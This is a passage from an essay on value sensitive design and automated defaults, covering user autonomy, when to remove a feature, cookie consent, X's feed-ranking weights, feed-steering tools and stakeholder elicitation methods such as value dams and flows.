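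In a workshop announcement the year before, Friedman and Nissenbaum had defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They wrote that autonomy may suffer when something "unduly" constrains a person's actions, which implies that some constraints are acceptable. Their example was a colleague they called Jim, who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office. It worked very well, but neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether someone was watching or listening after a call. He taped a card over the lens that he could flip up and down, and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. Better picture quality would not have resolved Jim's objection, but he wanted an off switch rather than to have the camera removed.

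For the workshop, the two organisers described four ways in which a system can undermine autonomy:

1. It lacks a capability that users need to reach their goals, such as Jim's off switch.
2. It has the capability but makes it too complicated to use.
3. It hides how it works, so users cannot tell whether it follows their principles.
4. Its makers give users a false idea of what it does.

As an example of the third problem, a mail or news filter may give very good results without the user knowing why it deleted a message or passed over a story. The four problems also have obvious remedies short of removal: adding or simplifying a control, explaining the rules, or correcting the description. An owner who cites autonomy as a reason to remove a default should explain why none of these would be enough.

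Workshop participants also discussed cases in which less control is better. One had built software for the US Navy that taught students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them understood the plant well, but the Navy wanted everyone to learn a single procedure because crews rotate and a fixed routine is safer under stress. Standard interfaces also restrict people in some ways but save them from relearning every program. Giving up control over a small task can help someone pursue the goals they care about, as when a programmer lets an AI assistant write routine code.

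The answer depends on whether the automated choice is part of something people want to decide for themselves. Someone who posts a photo of a parking sign probably loses nothing when software crops it, while an artist may lose the point of the picture. The same default affects both, which favours making it easy to override. The case for removal is stronger when the people who lose control have no practical way to regain it. Indirect stakeholders are often in this position. For example, a person in someone else's photo cannot change the crop, whatever settings the platform offers the person who posts it.

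In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also treat control as a matter of degree. They argue that developers can decide how independently an agent acts, whatever its capabilities, and define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. By analogy, a person who crops a photo by hand is an operator, one who confirms a suggested crop is an approver, and Twitter's old system made everyone an observer. An objection to being an observer is a reason to give users more control, but it takes a further argument to show that the system's owner should make them operators.

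### Can the method lead to "no feature"?

Much of the founding chapter favors adjusting a feature over removing it. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to usually treat value conflicts as "constraints on the design space" rather than as either/or choices. They admit that some designs support one value only by hindering another, but in such cases they advise discussing the matter with stakeholders until a set of workable solutions emerges, which assumes that such solutions exist. When values conflict with a company's economic interests, they expect the method to help by suggesting alternative designs. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, describes a commitment to "progress (not perfection)", which suits an owner improving a feature better than one deciding whether to have it.

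Weizenbaum's question about whether people need these things, and Friedman and Hendry's option of not building, do leave room for refusal. In a separate summary of the method, Friedman quotes a longer passage in which Weizenbaum says that people who claim autonomy and dignity cannot accept a technology as inevitable, and that individual computer scientists "can and must decide". Projects have also left out functions in practice. For example, the designers of one code-sharing system chose not to record who searched it. But they still built the system, and omitting a function is easier than giving up a whole product.

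The advice to treat conflicts as constraints can lead to "no feature", because a set of constraints may rule out every design. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle conflicting values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value, reinterpret what the values require, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. Setting minimums leads most clearly to removal. Suppose an owner decides that a summary must not mislead readers about medicines and must not replace the original article. If no version meets both conditions, the owner should not offer the summary. To reach this result, the owner has to set the minimums before looking at the designs.

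Reinterpreting the values carries the opposite risk, because an owner who wants to keep a feature can loosen the requirements repeatedly until the feature passes. Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, recounts Van de Poel's example of biofuels, which cut greenhouse gas emissions but compete with food crops. Changing the requirement from no competition with food to as little as possible makes some biofuels acceptable. That may be reasonable, but Van de Poel insists that the new requirement still has to respect the underlying value.

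Designers may also lean towards building whatever they are asked to assess. Participants in Kathrin Bednar's doctoral research analysed a technology from several ethical perspectives and wrote down arguments for and against it. They remained optimistic and largely ignored their own critical arguments, which Bednar called a pro-technology bias. A thorough conceptual investigation may therefore identify good reasons for removal without changing anyone's mind. Owners could reduce this risk by including "no feature" among the options from the start and asking what each design offers over having no feature.

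Weighing harms and benefits can lead to the conclusion that a feature should not exist. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) concludes that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits, because such agents could override human control. It finds a better balance of risk and benefit in semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. Its conclusion therefore rules out only one end of a scale of autonomy. The owner of a content-selection feature can likewise reject selection that nobody can see or change and still accept a suggestion that the user has to approve.

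### Research on when not to design

A separate body of research asks directly when designers should do without a technology. Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), proposed three questions:

1. Could an equally good approach use simpler technology or none?
2. Would the technology cause more trouble or harm than the situation it is meant to improve?
3. Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer in place of the actual problem?

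They illustrate the first question with a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to find the best spot for tomatoes. Gardeners have managed without sensors for centuries, and neighbours can give advice. For the second, they cite a design for a handheld device for taking notes in church. Its designers had studied how people already took notes, but participants feared that using a computer would disturb the inner stillness they came for. A typical usability test could easily have missed this harm.

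The third question adds the most to the perfect-performance test because it explains how a feature can meet its target and still fail. Baumer and Silberman give the example of a carbon calculator that compares the emissions of two cars. It cannot compare those emissions with the pollution from a hybrid's battery, and it does not prompt users to consider taking the bus. Automated content selection often involves a similar substitution. Software can estimate where people will look in a photo, which is different from what the photo is about. Clicks are also easier to predict than whether a post was worth reading. When the substitute is the problem, the owner should first look for a better one and consider removing the feature if none exists.

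The questions do not transfer perfectly to defaults, because Baumer and Silberman ask whether designers should build a system at all and say that their point is not about leaving out single features. A company that removes an automated crop still runs a social network. They also suggest that researchers study "extravention", the removal of a technology from a setting, to learn how it was connected to people's habits. This advice is useful for owners because the best argument against building something may not justify taking it away from people who have come to rely on it.

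Pierce, in *Undesigning Technology* (2012), deals more fully with technologies that already exist. He argues that designers can deliberately undo technology as well as create it, and he describes a range of ways to do so. Inhibition discourages particular uses, as speed bumps do. Displacement moves a technology out of its usual place, such as a television out of the living room. Erasure eliminates an existing technology altogether, and foreclosure stops one before it has fully emerged. Pierce also distinguishes several narrower forms, which have close parallels in content selection:

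| Pierce's term | Meaning | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-inhibiting option | A setting that lets people limit their own later use | A viewer tells a video app to stop after two episodes |
| Restoration | Bringing back something that a technology displaced | A social network returns to a feed in order of time |
| Removal | Taking a technology out of one context but not all | A news app drops summaries from medical articles |
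| Exclusion | Keeping a technology out of a context | A company never offers autoplay on children's accounts |

Pierce's framework adds options between tuning a feature and removing it entirely. An owner who concludes that a summary should not appear automatically for every reader could move it behind a button, and one who worries only about certain topics could remove it from those. The framework does not include criteria for choosing among these forms. Pierce takes the reasons for undoing a technology mostly from other work, including Baumer and Silberman's questions. He also draws on the design theorist Tony Fry, who held that creating anything requires destroying something else, so designers should make sure that the exchange is worth it. The same reasoning applies to removing a default, which can destroy practices that grew up around it.

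Both papers are mainly for designers and researchers. In *When not to design, build, or deploy*, Biega, Fish and colleagues (2020) connect the question to how societies collectively decide which technologies they need and want. On this view, a company could ask all the right questions about a feed that millions of people use and still lack the standing to answer them alone.

### The missing ethical theory

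Each of these approaches eventually requires someone to judge which harms matter most. In a widely cited objection, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design offers no basis for that judgement. *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) reports her argument that the method cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". On her view, it therefore gives designers no principled way to rank conflicting values.

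Manders-Huits also warned that designers who let stakeholders' views settle the matter are deriving what ought to be from what people value. Suppose 90% of an app's users like a crop that tends to leave out people in wheelchairs. A survey can show that they like it, but it can't show that keeping it is right, however many users it covers. In *Values and Pragmatic Action* (2009), Manders-Huits and Zimmer reviewed two attempts to bring ethics into engineering teams. The main challenges they identified included competing values, the role of the person who argues for values within a team, and the need to justify a framework of values.

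The founders state in their 2006 chapter that "is" does not imply "ought", and Friedman holds in a later summary that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them. Slavery does not become acceptable because a society practises it. This position answers the charge that the method reduces ethics to opinion polling, but it does not identify which values have this standing. The argument for removing Twitter's crop relied on people's control over how their photos appear, and one could reasonably ask whether such control is a moral value or a preference shared by artists and photographers.

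Another reply is to use explicitly supported values, which designers commit a system to in advance, as the UrbanSim team did. Designers then do not have to infer their standards from a survey. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree that designers should state their values openly, partly because earlier critics had found that researchers often presented their own moral views as impartial. Outsiders can also hold a company to values it has publicly committed to.

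In the cropping case, though, the decision would have depended on which commitment Twitter made. If it had committed to freedom from bias, it would have had to end the disparity between groups, which tuning might have done. A commitment to users' control over their own posts would have called for a manual tool, an uncropped picture or at least an easy override. If Twitter had committed to fast, convenient browsing, it could have defended the old crop. Advance commitments make a decision more consistent and easier to check, but someone still has to justify the commitments.

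Van de Poel defends the choice not to base the method on a single theory. Some critics complain that it has no ethical basis and others that it assumes universal values, and he takes this to show that designers have to work amid real moral disagreement. He wants designers and stakeholders to examine together whether there are good reasons for the stakeholders' values, rather than accept them at face value. They may reach what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a course of action for different reasons. Artists who wanted their work intact, people worried about racial bias and people who did not want to be cut out of a friend's photo could all have agreed on showing the whole picture. People who liked to scan many posts quickly would have had less reason to agree. Van de Poel also warns that negotiated compromises can favour the most powerful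 participants, and on a commercial platform that is usually the company.

Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that design teams adopt a "mid-level" ethical theory. In their view, grand principles such as maximising happiness are too abstract to settle particular cases, and reasoning only from case to case hides the principles that connect them. A mid-level theory consists of a few principles that hold unless a stronger obligation overrides them, and its users work out what each principle requires in a given field. It should also be simple enough for people without training in philosophy. Their examples include the capability approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be, and the principles Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

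Twitter's old crop did poorly on three of the four medical principles. It was unjust because it treated groups unequally, it caused harm when it demeaned the people in a photo, and it limited autonomy because the person posting the photo couldn't decide how it looked. It did some good by saving viewers time. A tuned crop with an easy override would satisfy justice and go a long way towards respecting autonomy, but some harm to people in other users' photos would remain. Whether that harm outweighs a small convenience to millions of viewers depends on how much weight one gives each principle, and Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people can weigh such principles very differently.

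They also expect followers of rival moral theories to agree at this middle level. In the cropping case, those followers would probably agree that racial disparity is wrong, but they might well disagree about removing the crop. A utilitarian could keep a tuned crop because many small time savings add up, while someone who puts rights first could deny that convenience justifies control over another person's image.

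Others have proposed different foundations. Two papers from 2020, *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* and *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, build on the capability approach, which the second uses as a procedure for making decisions. Reijers and Gordijn, in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (2019), would replace values with virtues as the central idea. Umbrello, in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, responds that designers can combine the two. Few researchers have taken up any such proposal for AI. Cociancig and Heuer found that only two of 37 studies derived their values from an explicit ethical theory.

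Kozlovski doubts that a theory would resolve every conflict. Some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. He imagines one nuclear reactor that scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and another that scores 3 and 9. Adding these scores makes no sense because they are in different units. A minimum standard may settle the choice, for example if a 3 for security is unacceptable. Otherwise, it may be that neither reactor is better and the two are not equally good. Kozlovski calls this relation "parity" and argues that designers can still choose rationally when it holds.

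Twitter's choice of a replacement may have been of this kind, since an uncropped picture protects the people in it and a tool for choosing the focal point saves space. A company could defend either option, so it could not justify a claim that ethics required the one it chose.

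## Technical investigation: the options between tuning and removal

Owners who know what people object to still have to find out what they could build instead, which is the purpose of the technical investigation. Designers either examine an existing technology or build one to support values they have already identified. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a notification service for office teams. When a worker's wish for privacy conflicts with her colleagues' wish to know what she is doing, the service's code gives priority to privacy. An owner can do much of the technical investigation before surveying anyone.

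### The cookie study and the default it left in place

The founders' project on web cookies used both forms, and it dealt with an automated default: what a browser does with a cookie when the user has given no instructions. The team drew its five criteria for informed consent from sources such as the Belmont Report, which sets out US principles for protecting people who take part in research. Each criterion sets a condition:

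- Disclosure: the user gets accurate information about the benefits and harms she can reasonably expect.
- Comprehension: she interprets that information correctly.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces her decision.
- Competence: she has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- Agreement: she has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and she can withdraw later.

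*Cookies and web browser design*, by Millett, Friedman and Felten, reports the team's review of existing browsers. The dates come from a 2001 University of Washington lecture on the study, *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online*. In April 1995 Netscape accepted cookies invisibly, and users could not refuse them. By summer 1996 they could decline cookies one at a time, and by summer 1997 they could turn them off. But in the winter of 2001, Netscape 6.01 still accepted every cookie by default. To change the setting in the 1999 browsers, users had to go through at least three levels of menus.

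The team identified six remaining problems, including the default itself. The lecture proposes specific remedies for most of the others, such as extra fields in the cookie dialog box for a cookie's purpose, benefits and risks. For the default, it only describes what a remedy should achieve. The new default should preserve informed consent without overwhelming people with questions, and it would probably have to differ for novices and experts.

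The sidebar that the team added to the Mozilla browser did not supply that remedy, because it listed a cookie only after the browser had accepted it. Someone who never looked at the sidebar collected the same cookies as before. The redesign gave users information and tools that made opting out easier, but it left the automated default unchanged.

This was a partial success by the study's criteria. It improved disclosure and people's ability to withdraw, but it is harder to argue that someone agreed to a cookie that was set while she was reading something else. A browser that instead asked about every cookie would have failed the team's sixth criterion, minimal distraction. One that refused every cookie would have distracted nobody at first, but it would have broken sites that use cookies to keep people logged in.

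An owner can avoid mistaking better controls for a new default by checking what a redesign would change for someone who never uses those controls. The Mozilla redesign changed nothing for such a user. Mozilla took up the default years later, as a separate decision. ITIF's *Privacy Zealots Say "Cookies for Me, None for Thee"* (2013), an op-ed from a technology policy think tank, reports that Mozilla planned to block third-party cookies in future versions of Firefox. ITIF objected that large-scale blocking could do serious damage. A blocking default affects every site that relies on the blocked cookies, not only the sites whose cookies a user deletes through a sidebar.

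In a more recent field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025, *Designing Consent*) randomly varied the banners that ask people to accept cookies. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. When some options took extra clicks to reach, many people switched to easier ones. An owner who adds a control therefore also has to decide how many clicks it should take to reach.

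### How a ranked feed puts posts in order

A cookie setting has only a few possible values, but a ranked feed offers many more places to intervene. X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. A model predicts how likely that person is to take various actions on each post, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

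Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as replying, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Suppose a simple feed counts only replies and likes:

| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score if replies weigh 10 and likes 1 | Score if replies weigh 1 and likes 10 | Score if both weigh 1 |
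|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The model makes the same predictions throughout, but the order depends on the weights. A comes first unless the weight on replies falls below seven-eighths of the weight on likes, in which case B does. Equal weights are not neutral, since they put A slightly ahead. More data could improve the predictions but could not show which weights are right, because that is a judgement about what the feed is for.

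JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predicted actions in the real calculation. A reply had a weight of 5 and a like 0.5, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the example. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20 and reporting the post −234. The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance is usually tiny, and a small weight would give it almost no influence.

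X then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by friends, meaning people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows. Using only X's weights for replies and likes, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.16 before these adjustments. If a stranger wrote A and B is a friend's original post, A falls to 0.39 and B rises to 0.46. B then ranks first, even though the viewer is five times as likely to reply to A.

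Outsiders can do this arithmetic only because X published the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that an earlier release, in January, did little to help people understand the system. On most platforms, only the owner can carry out this part of a technical investigation.

### Seven ways to change the feed

An owner can change the numbers in this formula, let users change them, or stop using the formula. The options below are ordered roughly from tuning to removal.

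| Option | Harms it can reach | Effort for the user | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Too much of something the model already predicts, such as replies | None | The owner changes a number |
| New objective | Harms from pursuing the wrong target, such as clicks | None, or an occasional survey | The owner may need new data and a retrained model |
| User-set weights | A poor fit between the feed and one person's wishes | Stating preferences and revising them | The user can, if the system keeps an editable record |
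| Choice among feeds | Dependence on one company's judgement | Finding and comparing feeds | The user switches back |
| Opt-in ranking | Ranking for people who never asked for it | One step for those who want ranking | Users can switch either way, but the owner has to move everyone else to restore the old default |
| Order of time | Harms from predicting what people will do | More scrolling to find what matters | Easy while the ranking model still runs, slower once the owner retires it |
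| No feed | Harms from any feed, including endless scrolling | Searching or visiting accounts one by one | Hard, because people and posters have to rebuild their habits |

Changes that require less effort from a user are often harder for her to reverse. New weights, for example, require no action from her, but she cannot undo them and may not know about them.

### New weights and new objectives

Changing the weights can do a lot to reduce harm that comes from an action the model already predicts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but users often replied to posts that clashed with their values. The ranking system seemed to learn heavily from those replies and to show users more such posts.

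Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that make people angry enough to engage. He said the extra weight for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier called this a "15x boost", but in the code JOPR examined, the change adds 15 to a base of 5, making the weight four times as large. The study's data predate the change, so his figure cannot be checked against them. Still, his explanation is plausible because the bonus favours conversations between people who know each other over arguments with strangers.

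Changing the weights has less effect on what the model has learned. An expert quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns that anger keeps people on a platform, without anyone writing a rule for it. If so, shifting weight from replies to reposts may achieve little, since angry posts attract both. X's bonus changed whose replies counted the most, but it still did not require the model to distinguish quarrels from friendly exchanges.

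A new objective would have to make such distinctions. Ranking posts by what users later say was worth their time, for example, means collecting their answers and training a model to predict them. This can take little of users' time. X's code already reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Choosing the objective is harder. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe their study of such systems as an exercise in value sensitive design. They argue that designers may be unable to avoid bad outcomes without also defining good ones. An owner who bans the promotion of false news, for instance, must still decide which true stories to put first.

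Owners can easily reverse a change of weights, and they make such changes often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's public code by a user called Mick, tracks the penalty for a post the viewer will probably mark "not interested". The penalty went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Meanwhile, the weight on likes rose from 0.5, the value JOPR found in August, to 0.708. Relative to the weight of a like, the penalty therefore fell from about 86 times to about 79 times, although someone who followed only the penalty would have thought it was getting harsher.

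This flexibility helps an owner who has made a mistake, but it also means a repair may not last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had updated its published weights soon after releasing them in 2023, and argued that platforms should give people more explicit and intuitive controls.

### Letting users steer

Some recent systems let people steer a feed in ordinary language. On Meta's Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes her feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The short duration limits the damage from a badly worded request, but someone who always wants fewer posts about a subject has to keep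 asking in public. A person who is trying to stop drinking may not want to do that.

Meta's engineers describe a more elaborate system. In the one presented by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, people can type, speak or tap buttons to say what they want. A language model turns these requests into a profile and scores each candidate post by how well it matches. Posts that match something the user dislikes get a negative score, and the system drops any post below a set threshold. It orders the rest by this formula:

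final score = α × match with the user's requests + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a user asks for posts about gardening. A gardening post scores 0.9 for the match and 0.2 for engagement, while a celebrity story scores 0.1 and 0.8. If α, the weight on the match, is 0.7, the gardening post wins by 0.69 to 0.31. If α is 0.3, the celebrity story wins by 0.59 to 0.41. The interfaces that Xu and colleagues describe let users state their interests but not set α. A request for more of something is therefore weighed against predicted engagement, whereas a request for less can remove a post altogether. In live tests, the system made feeds more relevant and improved how users felt about them, but it does not address the objection that feeds should not be ranked by engagement at all.

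Other researchers have ranked feeds by users' stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted to see more of, and a language model labelled posts by the values they expressed. The resulting rankings did not correlate with the engagement rankings, which tended to favour individualistic values, so engagement scores were a poor guide to what these participants said they wanted. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts a good feed should put first. They judged the feed as a whole, considering whether it had a good balance of perspectives. Users cannot express this preference with a "show less" button under a single post.

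People also find it hard to write their own rules. Someone who asks for local news may forget to say whether that includes crime reports or high-school football. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed an interview that helps people notice such gaps, and used it to build custom feeds on Bluesky, a social network where outside developers can publish feeds for others to choose. Participants significantly preferred the interview-based feeds to ones based on descriptions they had written themselves. But the interviews took longer than writing a description, and people who only mildly dislike a default may not put in the extra time.

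*PILOT* (2025), a research system for designing feeds, focuses on making changes easy to undo. It stores each preference as an entry in a list, and users can pause, edit or delete an entry or restore an earlier version of the whole list. A language model helps people put their wishes into words, but a fixed procedure, not the model, scores and reorders posts, so a user who dislikes a change can trace it to an entry in her list. Tracing a change is harder in Meta's system, where a language model also scores posts.

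*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users choose from audited ranking algorithms, compare the results side by side and modify the code. Communities could also publish feeds based on shared values. The paper also proposes a daily vote on a temporary priority for the feed, such as more local news. The vote would give users collective control, but those who lost would still get a priority they had voted against.

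None of these tools does much for indirect stakeholders. If strangers are sharing a humiliating video of a man, he cannot protect himself by changing his own feed, and he may not have an account. The people who enjoy the video have no reason to filter it out. To prevent this kind of harm, the owner has to change what the system shows other people, through new weights, a new objective or removal.

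Controls can also fail the people who use them. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice large effects from controls that work. An owner therefore cannot rely on satisfaction ratings to learn whether a control works. It is more reliable to change the setting and measure how much the feed changes. A control that works could still harm users if the platform grants every request. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse some requests, for instance when a person who appears to have an eating disorder asks for dieting videos.

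### Every replacement is another default

X opens on the "For You" feed, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* notes. If the company made ranking opt-in, the app would have to open on something else. The usual candidate is a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first. One reason to favor this option is that, in the study of X users, posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, while the ranking tended to amplify posts that did not.

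But a time-ordered feed favours people who post often. Suppose a woman follows 20 accounts. If 19 of them post once a day and the other posts 19 times, half of her feed comes from that one account, though she may be no more interested in it than in the others. The feed also favours whoever posted just before she opened the app, which helps organisations that can schedule posts for busy hours. X's ranking partly corrects for frequent posting. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. X would lose this correction if it switched to a plain time-ordered feed. It could limit each account to three posts a day, but someone would have to choose the limit, and the feed would no longer show everything in order of time.

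An owner must also decide which posts a time-ordered feed includes. Nobody could read every post on X as it appears, so such a feed normally leaves out strangers. This protects people from strangers' ragebait but makes it harder for new writers to find readers. X's ranked feed can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place. In a feed limited to followed accounts, people who don't follow that author won't see the post unless someone reposts it. The owner must also decide whether to include reposts and replies, and each choice helps some posters and hurts others.

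Having no feed at all does not avoid the problem. People would have to search for posts or visit accounts one by one, which favours accounts whose names they remember. Stray and colleagues point out that people cannot search for news of events they have not heard of. If the owner offers a list of followed accounts instead, the list has to be in some order, and alphabetical order would bring back the bias in Friedman's example of the organ database.

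An owner therefore has to examine a replacement default as carefully as the automated one, and the replacement may itself require automation. Cheng and colleagues propose a feed in which each opinion is as visible as it is common among the platform's users, so that a few prolific accounts could no longer crowd out everyone else. But the owner would need software to estimate which opinions users hold and which ones each post expresses.

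## Empirical investigation: asking those affected and turning answers into a decision

Once owners know what each option would show to people who don't make a choice, they can ask those people, and anyone else the feature affects, what they think of each option. Researchers who use value sensitive design call this elicitation, and they have a rule called value dams and flows for turning the answers into a decision. The interview techniques suit automated defaults well, but the rule suits them less well because it can reject every option, including the replacement default.

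### Asking why, then asking again

Friedman and colleagues suggest asking whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to do something, and then asking why. In their example, an older person comments on a video system that lets relatives check on her. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When the interviewer asks why again, she says she might have a new friend and that it is none of their business. Her first answer reveals a tension between wanting her family not to worry and wanting to control what they learn, and her second shows that the value at stake is privacy. The answers suggest a design that reports a visit without identifying the visitor.

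Asking "why" a second time can also help distinguish a feature that needs fixing from one that should not exist. Suppose a woman says it is not all right for software to choose which part of her photo others see first. If her only reason is that the software cut out her sister, a better model might satisfy her. If she goes on to say that nobody else should decide how her family appears, a better model will not resolve her objection. A survey that recorded only her "no" would not show which objection she had.

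Friedman and colleagues advise interviewers to define the value beforehand and then ask about a hypothetical case, an everyday event or something the person has just done. Blunt questions such as "What is privacy?" work less well, because people cannot easily describe many of the concepts they use. Interviewers can also change one detail at a time, as when researchers in one study asked people how comfortable they would be with searching public records by state, then by city, and so on down to a home address and a full name. The owner of a ranked feed could ask people about ranking holiday photos, then local news, then election news. If people object only when asked about election news, the owner may need to remove the ranking only there.

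Value scenarios are short stories about what happens when many people use a technology for a long time. In one, a father secretly installs a tracking app on his 14-year-old son's phone after a colleague tells him that parents who don't are negligent. He also learns a lot about his son's best friend, and he loses his son's trust when the boy finds out. A product demonstration probably wouldn't cover the effect on the friend or the pressure from other parents.

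Stakeholders can write the stories too. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people how a mobile phone could help keep someone like them safe. One young man wrote that he would record police officers who harassed him. Another rejected the idea that a phone would help, because someone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up for it. The researchers had asked only how a phone could help, so they could not have counted on getting this answer. An owner who wants to know whether stakeholders think a feature should exist at all would do better to ask them directly.

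Mock-ups and field trials let people react to something they have never used. Designers often keep mock-ups rough so that people see the design as open to change. Mock-ups of a content-selection feature are easy to make, since the feature's owner can show people their own photos or feed under each option, including the replacement default.

To turn the answers into data, researchers then write a coding manual that defines each category of reason and gives a few sample answers. The manual for interviews about a camera in a public plaza was 36 pages long and distinguished, for example, objections based on privacy from those based on owning one's image.

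### Asking the people on the screen

That camera belonged to the project in which office workers watched a live view of the plaza on a large screen. Friedman and colleagues explain that the researchers asked the watchers and the passers-by on the screen some of the same questions. Men who were filmed were more likely than men who watched to be concerned about the display of people's images. Women's answers did not differ between the two groups.

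Researchers who had asked only the watchers would therefore have judged women's concern fairly accurately but underestimated men's. They could not have corrected the error by assuming that everyone on camera minds a little more than the watchers do, because the error affected only the estimate for men.

The watchers' benefit was also smaller than a simple count of glances suggested. In early results, people looked at the screen as often as others looked at a real window, but the window relieved mild stress more when people looked for 30 seconds or longer. Anyone arguing for the screen has to weigh this modest benefit to one group against another's loss of privacy.

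Someone who appears in a friend's photo is in much the same position as the passers-by. A platform can easily survey its users, but the people in their photos may not have accounts. The plaza researchers could find passers-by at the plaza, and there is no obvious equivalent online. Asking users to switch roles is a partial substitute. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants answered first as the parent of a teenager with the app and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend had it. A platform could likewise ask users about photos they had posted and then about photos in which they appeared. This would reach users as indirect stakeholders, but not people who have never joined.

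### Value dams and flows

Interviews usually leave an owner with several options and some disagreement about each. Value dams and flows is a procedure for narrowing the list:

1. List the design options.
2. Find out what share of stakeholders strongly objects to each one and what share finds it appealing.
3. Strike out every option whose share of strong objectors reaches a set threshold. These options are the value dams.
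4. Among the rest, put forward those that many stakeholders like. These are the value flows.

Checking for strong objections before counting support can change the decision. Suppose 92% of people like one option and 8% strongly object to it, while 20% like another and nobody objects. A majority vote picks the first option, but a 7% limit on strong objections rules it out and leaves only the second. The limit gives a small minority a veto, which makes sense if a strong objection is more likely than a mild preference to indicate real harm.

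Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a threshold of about 7 to 10% and call the choice of a suitable figure "an open research question". For flows, they specify only "a good percentage" of stakeholders.

### Three early uses

Miller and colleagues (2007) first applied the rule to a system that employees of a large software company used to share code and answer each other's questions. The employees' concerns included privacy, anonymity and reputation. The researchers used the rule to choose company policies as well as software features. For example, anonymous posting was a software feature, but managers had to decide whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. The owner of a default can also apply the rule to the policies that govern it, since people may object to a ranked feed that the company can change without notice but accept the same feed if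 the company has to announce changes.

The second project concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that communicate wirelessly. Researchers had shown in 2008 that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator model or make it deliver a large shock. A security system has to keep such people out but let hospital staff in during an emergency. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, showed mock-ups of eight systems to 13 patients at a Boston clinic. Eleven gave usable ratings:

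| How the system controls access | Liked it | Disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Password engraved on a medical alert bracelet | 0% | 27% |
| Password in a visible tattoo | 9% | 55% |
| Password in a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while the patient wears it | 0% | 36% |
| The same wristband, which also calls for help and warns of magnets | 45% | 27% |
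| The same wristband, with an extra function the patient chooses | 0% | 36% |
| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 27% | 18% |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 27% | 0% |

With a threshold of 7 or 10%, the rule eliminates seven of the eight devices, including the most popular. It leaves the device held by medical staff, which only three of the 11 patients liked. Even that result is uncertain, because if 10% of all patients disliked the device, a random sample of 11 would include none of them almost a third of the time.

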